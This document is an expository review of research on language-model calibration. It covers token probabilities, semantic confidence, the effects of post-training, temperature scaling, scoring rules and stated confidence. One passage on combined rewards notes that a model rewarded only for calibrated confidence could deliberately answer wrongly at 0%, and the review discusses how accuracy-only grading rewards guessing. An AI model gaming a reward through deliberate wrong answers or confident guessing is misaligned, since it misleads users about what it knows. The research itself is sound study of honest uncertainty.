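In base models, token probabilities often match the fraction of answers that are correct. There would be no reason for this if the probabilities measured only wording. The simplest evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, where one letter stands for the whole answer, so its probability isn't split among paraphrases.

### Letters as answers

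Kadavath and colleagues tested their four base models on all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench, a large, varied set of tests, and on several other exams. The prompt labeled the options (A), (B), (C) and so on, and the researchers measured the probability the model gave each letter. The largest model was well calibrated, even on LogiQA, a set of hard logic questions, and TruthfulQA, which includes common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and also improved when the prompt contained five worked examples. Across the BIG Bench tasks, calibration had no noticeable relation to accuracy, so a model could do badly on a task and still have suitably low confidence.

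Kadavath and colleagues expected calibrated probabilities only when the prompt listed the answer options. Without the options, probability is split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". The best early evidence that token probabilities can measure confidence in answers therefore came from a format that avoids this problem.

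Replacing the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse. The largest model chose that option too rarely, and even 20 worked examples did not help. The letter probabilities evidently reflected how the concrete options compared with one another, not whether any of them was right. When asked about one option at a time instead, the largest model gave well-calibrated probabilities for "True" and "False", except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

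#### Nine chat models and a medical exam

The probabilities that post-trained models give to answer letters can also be informative. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam. Each model had to answer with a letter and then rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The study compared that rating with the token probability of the letter. It also found, for each model, the probability threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and measured accuracy above and below it.

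| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Accuracy above / below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% / 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% / 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% / 57% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 | 84% / 48% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 | 85% / 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.74 | 78% / 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 78% / 45% |
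| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% / 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 73% / 45% |

Token probability ranked the answers better for every model. The accuracy figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose each threshold using the same questions on which they measured accuracy. The advantage also held on exams from China, Taiwan, France and India. On the mainland Chinese exam, however, the token probabilities of the two weakest performers, Phi-3-Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, had AUROCs of only 0.56 and 0.59.

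Calibration was worse, and all nine models tended to be overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was less than 10 percentage points for GPT-4o but more than 40 for Phi-3-Mini. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) states the same combination in its title.

GPT-4's letter probabilities typically rounded to 100%, so its AUROC of 0.82 must depend on differences as small as that between 0.99 and 0.9999. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one option, and concluded that such scores are useless for judging individual questions. The medical results suggest this is too pessimistic, at least when the service reports probabilities precisely enough.

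Bentegeac and colleagues caution that their result may not apply to answers longer than one token. In their data, perplexity over the whole reply did worse than the letter alone. For Llama 3.1 70B, the AUROC was 0.77 for the whole reply and 0.84 for the letter.

### Grouping the strings

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the question to free-form answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, which the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted for 2026. They start with a collapsing function, $B$, which takes a question $x$ and a string $z$ and returns the class that the string belongs to. If $B$ sorts by meaning, "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall into the same class. The model's semantic confidence is the total probability of its most likely class:

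$$\text{conf}(x) = \max_k \sum_{z\,:\,B(x,z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

The model's confidence is the semantic probability of the answer it favours. If it answers Paris in 35 of 50 replies, Rome in 10 and Berlin in 5, its favoured answer is Paris and its estimated confidence is 0.7. The model is semantically calibrated if these confidences match how often its favoured answers are right.

The definition works for any function $B$. Multiple choice is the special case where $B$ maps each reply to its answer letter. A function that sorted replies by language or length would define another kind of calibration, and a model could have one kind without another. Calibrated next-token probabilities do not obviously guarantee calibration over meanings, because the pretraining penalty is not defined in terms of meanings.

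### What overconfidence costs in training

Suppose a base model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on a large group of questions but answers only 60% of them correctly, and suppose the training text gives the right answers. The probability of a string is the probability of its meaning times the probability of its wording given that meaning, so its log loss is the loss for meaning plus the loss for wording.

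On these questions, the penalty for whether the meaning is the favoured one averages

$$-0.6 \ln 0.7 - 0.4 \ln 0.3 = 0.696$$

Multiplying the probability of every string in the favoured class by 0.643, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1, lowers the model's confidence to 0.6 and this part of the penalty to 0.673. The rest of the penalty stays the same, because the relative probabilities of the strings within the class don't change, and neither do those of the other answers. So the model could have predicted its training text better just by being less confident.

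The same reasoning works for any confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$. Multiplying the favoured class by $e^t$ changes the average penalty by

$$\Delta(t) = \ln(1 - c + c\,e^t) - a\,t$$

The slope of this curve at $t = 0$ is $c - a$, confidence minus accuracy. If the two differ, moving confidence slightly towards accuracy lowers the penalty. If they are equal, the slope is zero, and because the curve bends upwards everywhere, no change in $t$, small or large, lowers the penalty.

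Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general statement. For any model, collapsing function and set of questions, the model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no reweighting of this kind would lower its average penalty. The reweighting may use a different $t$ at each confidence level. They call the second condition local loss optimality because it rules out only improvements from such reweighting, so a model can meet it and still know very little.

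Kalai and colleagues give a simpler version of the argument. They rescale the probabilities of all strings above a single threshold and show that the resulting measure of miscalibration is the slope of the training loss. Calibration at one threshold is a weaker property than calibration at every confidence level, but it still leads to the conclusion that a base model that predicts text well must sometimes generate falsehoods, even if its training text contains none. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already reached this conclusion in a more restricted setting.

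A calibrated model can still make false statements, because some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern that it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors but would predict the text badly. If a model has a well-calibrated confidence of 0.3 in a date, 70% of its sampled replies will give a different answer.

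### Predicting the answer before writing it

The theorem does not establish that real models are calibrated, because calibration also requires pretraining to find the improvements. A language model can change an answer's probability only by changing token probabilities, starting with the first token's.

To multiply the favoured class by $e^t$, the model has to adjust each candidate token in proportion to

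$$1 + (e^t - 1)\,g$$

where $g$ is the probability that the answer will end up in the favoured class if that token comes next. In the example, $e^t$ is 0.643. Suppose "Paris" always leads to the answer Paris, "It" leads there 80% of the time and "Rome" never does. The factors are then 0.643, 0.714 and 1. To apply them, the model needs to represent where each opening is likely to lead. It also needs its overall confidence, which determines whether to raise or lower the favoured answer at all.

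The theory therefore predicts calibration when a model can estimate its own distribution over answers from the question alone. For example, the model has to predict that it will answer "Paris" seven times in ten, not whether "Paris" is correct. This is plausible for a question about a capital city but much less so for a problem that takes a page of working.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove the link between calibration and the training penalty, but they call the whole mechanism a conjecture. They assume that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused, which earlier theoretical work partly supports. They also prove that a small circuit could make the required changes if it had the values of $g$, but not that training would produce such a circuit.

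### Over 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory on base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and the much harder SimpleQA, and from two mathematics sets, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, which consists mainly of competition-style problems. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, after a chain of thought. Every prompt contained five examples in the required style.

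For each question, the researchers drew 50 replies at a temperature of 1. A program extracted the final answers from short replies and chains of thought in mathematics. For the rest, a separate language model reduced each reply to a short answer and, on the factual questions, grouped answers with the same meaning. With 50 replies, a confidence of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.06, but each set had up to 10,000 questions, so these random errors largely average out. The researchers ran over 650 evaluations.

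| Model and style | Does the theory predict calibration? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base, word or sentence | Yes | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Base, chain of thought | No | Underconfident in mathematics |
| Post-trained, word or sentence | No | Often miscalibrated, mostly overconfident |
| Post-trained, chain of thought | No | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Base models that answered directly were about equally well calibrated whether they replied with one word or a sentence. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improves with size on multiple choice, so size may affect calibration differently there than in these direct answers.

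To test the proposed cause, the researchers added a small set of trainable weights to five Qwen2.5 base models and trained each to produce, straight from a GSM8K question, the mix of final answers that the original model would give. The original model was well calibrated where this mix was easy to learn and poorly calibrated where it was hard, as it was for chains of thought. The test doesn't require correct answers, so it could in principle be used to detect miscalibration on unlabelled questions. However, it covered only 15 combinations of model and response style from one model family, and a correlation across so few cases is modest evidence for the proposed cause.

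#### Underconfidence after reasoning

Reasoning makes base models underconfident even though it makes their answers more accurate. Suppose that 40% of a model's chains of thought reach the right answer and the other 60% are spread over dozens of different wrong answers. The right answer is the most common one, so it counts as the model's answer, with a confidence of 0.4. If this happens on every question, the model is 100% accurate but only 40% confident. Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak lead.

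In that example, 0.4 is still the correct probability that a single reply is right, but it is too low for the most common answer. Anyone who uses agreement between samples as confidence therefore needs to decide whether it describes a single reply or the most common answer.

### What is left of the thesis

These results support the paraphrase argument because the calibrated quantity is the total probability of each meaning, not the probability of the particular sentence the model wrote.

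The truth argument is weaker. Although a base model has learned only to predict text, its probabilities match its accuracy on trivia and mathematics once they are grouped by meaning. These probabilities must also distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent, because a score that varies between questions and is calibrated at each level is higher, on average, for right answers. For these models and questions, the distribution over strings gives calibrated confidence in the answer, even though the probability of any single string is misleading.

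The result applies only to the model's favoured answer, so a second choice with a probability of 0.2 need not be right 20% of the time. In a mixed set of questions, overconfidence about medicine could also cancel out underconfidence about history, although Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should prevent this where the model can easily tell the subjects apart.

Here, "right" means that the answer matches the kind of text the model learned from. Nakkiran and colleagues say that miscalibration on TruthfulQA would be consistent with their theory, because its questions target misconceptions that people often repeat. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA, but they showed the model the answer options, and this exam format may itself signal that a correct answer comes next.

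The most important restriction is that the theory does not guarantee calibration in models that are post-trained or that reason before they answer. The chatbots people use are post-trained, and many of them also reason first.

### What post-training does to the probabilities

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares six recent open models with their own base versions on MMLU. It also separates the effect of the training from that of the chat template, the set of markers that divides a conversation into turns. These are the calibration errors for four of the models:

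| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, no template | Instruction-tuned, with template | Accuracy, first → last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% → 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% → 79.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% → 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% → 58.1% |

Across all six models, instruction tuning raised calibration error by 0.131 on average and the chat template added another 0.027, while accuracy rose at both steps. After both steps, Gemma 3 4B's calibration error was almost the same as its share of wrong answers, which suggests that it was nearly always close to certain. The template may worsen calibration because it marks an answer as the model's own. On average, the models' P(True) for the same answer was 0.16 higher when it appeared in the assistant's turn than in the user's.

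Wagner and Abend argue that a reward for right answers turns a model's output probabilities from estimates into choices. If this causes the miscalibration, further training with the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining should harm calibration less. Nakkiran and colleagues checked this with three versions of Mistral 7B. One was the base model, and one had additional supervised training on example responses, which uses the same penalty. The third had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of responses that people or models preferred relative to ones they rejected. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised versions were better calibrated.

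One family of models isn't enough to settle the matter, and other results suggest that supervised training can do harm. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised training can significantly degrade calibration by itself, perhaps because it makes a model's internal representations less varied. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) followed OLMo-2, whose developers released every stage of training, on a related task, measuring how much probability would have to move for the model's samples to match a target distribution. The figure was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised training, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Supervised training accounts for about two fifths of the total increase.

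This result doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees calibration only on questions like those in the training data, because a set of example responses is much narrower than pretraining text. The result does show that blaming reinforcement learning alone is too simple. Nakkiran and colleagues wrote in their 2025 abstract that "RL instruction-tuning" breaks calibration, while their ICLR abstract uses the broader term "instruction-tuning procedures".

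#### Different training, different places to look

Post-training can also change where in a response the token probabilities are informative. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained one Qwen model on the same mathematics problems in three ways: by supervised training on a larger model's correct solutions, by reinforcement learning on final answers, and by distillation, in which the larger model supplies token probabilities for the smaller model's own attempts. Their confidence score measures how concentrated the next-token distribution is.

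Measured just before the first word of a solution, this score predicted whether the original model would solve the problem, with an average AUROC of 0.594. The average was 0.526 after supervised training, 0.644 after distillation and 0.320 after reinforcement learning. A value below 0.5 means that the model trained with reinforcement learning tended to be more certain of its next token on the problems it failed. That token only begins the solution, and a model can settle on a standard opening regardless of the problem's difficulty.

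The models ranked in a different order on complete solutions. Taking a majority vote among only the 10% of solutions with the highest average score raised the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the supervised model's from 59.8% to 54.4% and the distilled model's from 58.5% to 53.5%. The exact figures are uncertain because two of the four tests have only 30 problems each, but reinforcement learning clearly had not removed all the information about correctness.

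### Undoing the change with temperature

If post-training mainly sharpens a distribution, raising the temperature might restore it. Kadavath and colleagues tried this on a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people are likely to prefer. The model looked badly miscalibrated, but calculating the probabilities at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests.

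In a simple case, a single temperature can undo the effect of reward training on a model's probabilities. A model trained on rewards with a penalty for moving away from its earlier distribution ends up multiplying each old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. If the reward rises linearly with the logarithm of the old probability, as it might when likelier answers tend to be better, training raises each probability to a power and rescales the results to sum to 1. With a power of 2.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 become about 0.92, 0.06, 0.01 and 0.01. A temperature of 2.5 reverses this exactly by taking the 2.5th root of each new probability and rescaling again.

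Real rewards won't follow that pattern exactly, and Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive training might distort probabilities in ways that no temperature can correct. Adjusting the temperature this way is also only suitable for reading probabilities, not for generating text, since text sampled at 2.5 would contain far too many unlikely tokens.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a single temperature inadequate for later chat models in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*. Only a few tokens in a response state its facts, so a temperature that suits the whole response can leave the model overconfident on those tokens. They added one layer that uses the model's hidden states to set a separate temperature for each token. Like any change of temperature, this keeps the ranking of the candidate tokens the same. They trained the layer to spread probability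 evenly wherever the model's top token is wrong.

The layer's training data was a general set of instructions unrelated to the tests. These are the calibration errors for two of the models:

| Model and test | Unadjusted | One temperature | Temperature per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
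| Qwen 7B Chat, MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| Qwen 7B Chat, TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
| Qwen 7B Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 |

The separate temperatures helped in every case, though barely for Qwen on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, they improved Llama's Brier score from 0.480 to 0.264, but the model was right 32.2% of the time, so a constant confidence of 0.322 would have scored better, at 0.218. For the free-form tests, Xie and colleagues also used the average token probability of one response. This measure has the faults of averaging and does not group answers by meaning.

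*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) proposes a generalisation of single-temperature scaling and tests it on four open models, chosen because each was notably miscalibrated after RLHF or DPO.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Adjusting the temperature can reduce the miscalibration that post-training causes, but it leaves the incentive to guess in place. Kalai and colleagues checked for this incentive in ten prominent tests, including Humanity's Last Exam and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gives it partial credit at most. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that post-training will keep worsening calibration as long as developers measure only accuracy.

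Kalai and colleagues don't think that extra tests for hallucination would be enough while the main ones reward guessing. They propose changing the instructions of existing tests to state a confidence target, $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. For a model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

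which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a target of 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points, and an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of −1, so the model should abstain. At a target of 0, the rule is the same as ordinary marking. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) have since published their case against accuracy-based testing in *Nature*, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

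Such a rule would reward a model for recognising when it is likely to be wrong, but it would not make its token probabilities calibrated again. If the target is 0.5 and an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the best policy is still to give that answer every time, with a probability of 1. The model's uncertainty would affect whether it answers, but to learn more about that uncertainty, a user would have to ask for the model's confidence or change the target.

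## Confidence stated in words or numbers

The most direct way to learn how confident a model is would be to ask it. When a model answers a question and adds "80%", that number seems to avoid both objections to token probabilities. It applies to the claim rather than to one wording of it, so it is not split among paraphrases or other correct answers.

The truth argument also seems unconvincing here. If someone asks for the chance that the biased coin lands heads, rather than a guess, "60%" is the most accurate response. This is why Wagner and Abend prefer written probabilities to token probabilities.

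Lin and colleagues also describe practical advantages of stated confidence. Any system that produces text can state its confidence, even one that looks up its answers in documents and has no usable token probabilities. People without technical training can ask for it in their own terms, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. Whether the number a model writes is accurate remains an open question.

### GPT-3 and its arithmetic

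Lin and colleagues tested this in 2022 on the largest GPT-3, a base model that could not yet state its confidence reliably. They chose arithmetic partly because different problems are hard for GPT-3 than for people, so it could not succeed by imitating human doubts. They used 21 kinds of task, such as addition, rounding and finding remainders, and divided them into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the way the numbers were written.

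To make the training data, Lin and colleagues had GPT-3 answer 100 questions from each addition or subtraction sub-task, about 10,000 in all. They labelled every answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that sub-task. If it got 19 of the 100 questions right, all 100 answers received the label "19%". The labels are crude, since an easy question in a hard sub-task gets a low number. They stopped training after about 2,700 examples, when further training no longer improved how well the model's stated confidence matched whether each answer was right.

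They then tested the model on two sets of unfamiliar questions. Questions in the first set, such as "Name any prime number below 208", had several right answers. Those in the second had only one and were mostly multiplication and division. The table gives the mean squared error of each confidence score (the Brier score multiplied by 100), so lower is better.

| Confidence score | Several right answers | One right answer |
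|---|---|---|
| Stated as a number | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Stated as one of five labels | 29.0 | 12.7 |
| Token probability of the answer | 37.4 | 10.4 |
| Probability of "True", after training | 33.7 | 11.7 |
| Constant guess | 34.1 | 15.3 |

Token probability performed much worse than stated confidence when several correct answers divided the probability, and better when there was only one. This supports the paraphrase argument's general point about divided probability, though the experiment did not test paraphrase itself. The result is also evidence against the idea that token probabilities carry no information about whether a claim is true.

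Division is only part of the explanation. The trained probability of "True" applies to one answer at a time, so it isn't divided, yet it did almost as badly on the questions with several right answers. Those questions were much easier for GPT-3, with a median accuracy of 65% compared with 21% on the training tasks. A score fitted to the low accuracy of the training tasks will be too low on these easier questions. The constant guess, for example, was 31.1 percentage points below the true accuracy, which accounts for 0.311² = 0.097 of its squared error of 0.341. A constant equal to GPT-3's average accuracy would have had a squared error of 0.244, only slightly worse than the 0.220 of the stated numbers.

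The advantage of stated numbers also depended on the training set. When Lin and colleagues trained the model on multiplication and division instead, stated numbers scored 36.3 on the questions with several right answers, and token probabilities scored 37.4 (lower is better). On addition and subtraction, where each question has one right answer, token probabilities again did better, scoring 15.5 against 17.0 for stated numbers.

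### Asking chatbots

Post-trained models can state their confidence without special training. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked five such models for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it was correct. They compared this stated probability with the model's "conditional probability" for its answer. Most of the services did not return token probabilities, so they estimated the conditional probability by sampling ten answers and calculating the share that agreed in meaning with the most common one. This estimate therefore measures agreement in meaning, or semantic probability, rather than the probability of a particular string.

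These are the calibration errors on trivia questions and on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. For the last column of each group, the model had to give its four best guesses with a probability for each.

| Model | Trivia: agreement | One guess | Four guesses | Science: agreement | One guess | Four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
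| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Stated confidence was usually better calibrated, especially when the model had to consider alternatives. Tian and colleagues took that idea from psychology research, which found that people become less overconfident after thinking of reasons they might be wrong. Much of the benefit for the models may come simply from stating lower numbers. After rescaling, ChatGPT's Brier score on the science questions was 0.214 with one guess and 0.209 with four, while GPT-4's worsened from 0.165 to 0.185.

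Stated confidence was not clearly better than agreement among sampled answers at telling right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues measured how accurate a model is when it answers only the questions it is most confident about, averaged over all cut-offs. On trivia, agreement scored higher than a single stated confidence for GPT-4 (0.950 to 0.937), Claude 1 (0.915 to 0.839) and Llama 2 (0.865 to 0.793), and lower for ChatGPT and Claude 2.

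GPT-4's stated confidence was still poorly calibrated on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Its calibration error was 0.350 with one guess and 0.198 with four. Both are better than the 0.445 for agreement, but a user who trusted the numbers would still be badly misled. The way confidence was requested also affected calibration. When ChatGPT answered science questions first and stated its confidence only in a second turn, the error rose from 0.234 to 0.340.

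### A number is also a string

One objection to relying on stated confidence is that the model generates "80%" from a softmax over tokens, as it does any other text. If token probabilities only reflect how people write, the number a model gives for its own confidence might too.

Part of this objection confuses the probability of a number with the number itself. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to "90%", 0.3 to "80%" and 0.2 to "70%". The probabilities show how likely the model is to write each answer, while the percentages are the confidence it would report. Anyone with access to both can calculate a weighted average, here 83%. When Lin and colleagues did this, the squared error on questions with several right answers fell only from 22.0 to 21.5. The reader uses the meaning of the number and doesn't need a further confidence in it, so there is no endless regress.

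More seriously, a model that learned to write from people may produce the figures people like to use. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) counted percentages in several kinds of text. "100" was very common in newspapers, often in quotations from people declaring themselves certain, while "50" was more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. They then compared the texts with answers in which commercial chatbots expressed uncertainty. Hedging words that were common in the texts tended to be common in the answers too, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.53. The correlations for numbers were weaker, from 0.06 to 0.47. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the models were trained on those texts, so this is only suggestive evidence of copying.

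In their other experiment, whose results are harder to explain away, they asked six chatbots the same 250 trivia questions in different social settings. The model played an employee trying to impress a boss, a suspect under interrogation or a citizen addressing a monarch. How often the models expressed uncertainty, and how well calibrated they were, changed drastically with the role. A person's manner may change in the same way, but a good measure of what a model knows about trivia shouldn't depend on the role it is playing.

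Lin and colleagues' experiment provides the best early evidence that a model can do more than copy human text. The five labels in their table were first names, such as "john" and "sam", which worked very slightly better than meaningful words like "low" and "high". No text from people associates "sam" with a 30% chance of being right, so GPT-3 must have learned to connect the names to something about its answers. On the questions with one right answer, it used more than the obvious signs of difficulty: the names had an error of 12.7, compared with 17.7 for a simple statistical model that used only the operation, the number of digits and the number format. On the questions with several right answers, the two were nearly equal, at 29.0 for the names and 29.7 for the statistical model.

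#### Rating answers that someone else supplies

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested more directly what stated confidence depends on. They used five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets, including trivia and TruthfulQA. They filled in an answer in place of the model's own and had the model write only the probability that it was correct. The answer was either the reference answer or a plausible wrong one that another model had given to the same question.

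On average, the models stated only 0.056 more confidence in right answers than in plausible wrong ones. They gave both answers the same number in 46% of the pairs and gave the right answer a lower number in another 22%. When the answer was borrowed from an unrelated question, their average confidence was just 0.18. They evidently recognised which answers were of a suitable kind but had much more trouble recognising which one was true.

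The pairs are a hard test because they come from questions that at least one other model got wrong, and a model that doesn't know an answer should give similar numbers to two plausible candidates. That difficulty doesn't explain the result of another comparison, in which Kim and Kang supplied two correct forms of the same trivia answer, the standard one and an accepted alternative. The standard form received 0.114 more confidence, twice the difference between right and wrong answers. These models' stated confidence therefore depended on wording, when it was supposed to reflect only the claim.

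When a model had answered a question wrongly, it gave its own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one, even though it had not been told which answer was its own.

#### Which score wins can depend on the prompt

In their main experiment, Kim and Kang compared stated confidence with token probabilities for the same answers. They used Tian and colleagues' prompt to get an answer and a stated confidence, then calculated the answer's length-normalised probability after different prompts, including the bare question and the full prompt that had produced the answer.

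| Score, average of 20 combinations | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability, bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability, original request | 0.308 | 0.757 |

By AUROC, stated confidence looks much better than token probability measured after the bare question, and somewhat worse than token probability measured after the original request. The token scores had nearly the same calibration error under both prompts, but the errors ran in opposite directions. After the bare question, the scores averaged 0.149 and were mostly too low, while after the original request they averaged 0.732 and were always too high. A model is likely to answer a bare question with a full sentence, so it gives a short answer little probability even if it is sure the answer is right. The low probability reflects lexical confidence, meaning confidence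 in the wording, and asking for a short guess removes much of this effect.

In 8 of the 20 combinations, the score with the higher AUROC changed with the prompt, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers who compare the two scores should therefore report which prompt they took the token probability from. The natural choice is the prompt that produced the answer, and there token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than the models' stated confidence did. Kim and Kang found the same sensitivity to the prompt in models with up to 72 billion parameters, but they did not test closed models or models that reason before answering.

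### Making honesty the best policy

None of the models in Kim and Kang's study had been trained specifically to state accurate probabilities. Developers can do so with a proper scoring rule such as the squared error. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states $q$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term doesn't depend on $q$, and the first is zero only at $q = p$. If a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.24 when the model states 60%, and exaggerating to 90% raises it to 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33.

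Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply this rule to the tokens of the stated number. The model answers a question, and the program reads the probability $q_i$ that it gives to each percentage $i$ from 0 to 100. With $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the training penalty is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

If answers of a certain kind are right two-thirds of the time, the model does best by putting all its probability on "67%". This method only needs each answer to be labelled right or wrong, whereas Lin and colleagues needed the accuracy on each sub-task as a label.

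Training Llama 3.1 8B on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, cut its average calibration error over five question sets from 0.277 to 0.108 and raised its average AUROC from 0.592 to 0.674. Its error fell from 0.480 to 0.041 on HotpotQA but hardly changed on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. A Qwen model's average error fell less, from 0.378 to 0.287.

Li and colleagues also trained Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers. Llama's ratings had an average calibration error of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own ratings. Llama has no access to GPT-4o's internal state, so a well-calibrated rating may reflect how hard a question is rather than what the answering model knows, as with P(IK).

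#### Rewarding the answer and the number together

Reinforcement learning can improve the answers at the same time, but the two goals can conflict. A model that only has to state accurate probabilities can give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by giving 1 point for a right answer and subtracting the squared error of the stated confidence. An honest model then expects

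$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The table compares the expected rewards for an honest best guess with a 60% chance of being right and for a deliberate mistake.

| Reward | Best guess, "60%" | Deliberate mistake, "0%" |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.60 | 0 |
| Squared error only | −0.24 | 0 |
| Right answers and squared error | 0.36 | 0 |
| Right answers and logarithmic penalty | −0.07 | 0 |

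The logarithmic penalty is also a proper scoring rule, but it has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the point for a right answer.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on HotpotQA, after removing some of the passages needed to answer the questions so that the model would often have to guess. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Training and score | HotpotQA: calibration error | AUROC | Other sets: calibration error | AUROC |
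|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right answers only, stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right answers only, answer-token average | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Both rewards, stated confidence | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the combined reward was 62.1% accurate on HotpotQA, almost the same as the 63.0% of the model trained only for right answers, and its stated confidence there was very well calibrated. The token probabilities of the model trained only for right answers were badly calibrated, but they ranked the HotpotQA answers slightly better than the other model's stated confidence did. On the unfamiliar questions, the stated confidence was clearly better, but its calibration error of 0.21 was still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

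### Do reasoning models do better?

A model that reasons before it answers could detect a weak step and lower its confidence, but it is less clear whether it does. Damani and colleagues cite mixed results from 2025: Yoon and colleagues found that slow thinking can improve calibration, while Mei and colleagues found that reasoning models are overconfident and can become more so as they reason longer.

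Damani and colleagues' tests suggest that training matters more than asking a model to analyse its uncertainty before it states a number. For the model trained only for right answers, this analysis reduced the error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 without the analysis and 0.03 with it. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends this kind of reward by also using the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

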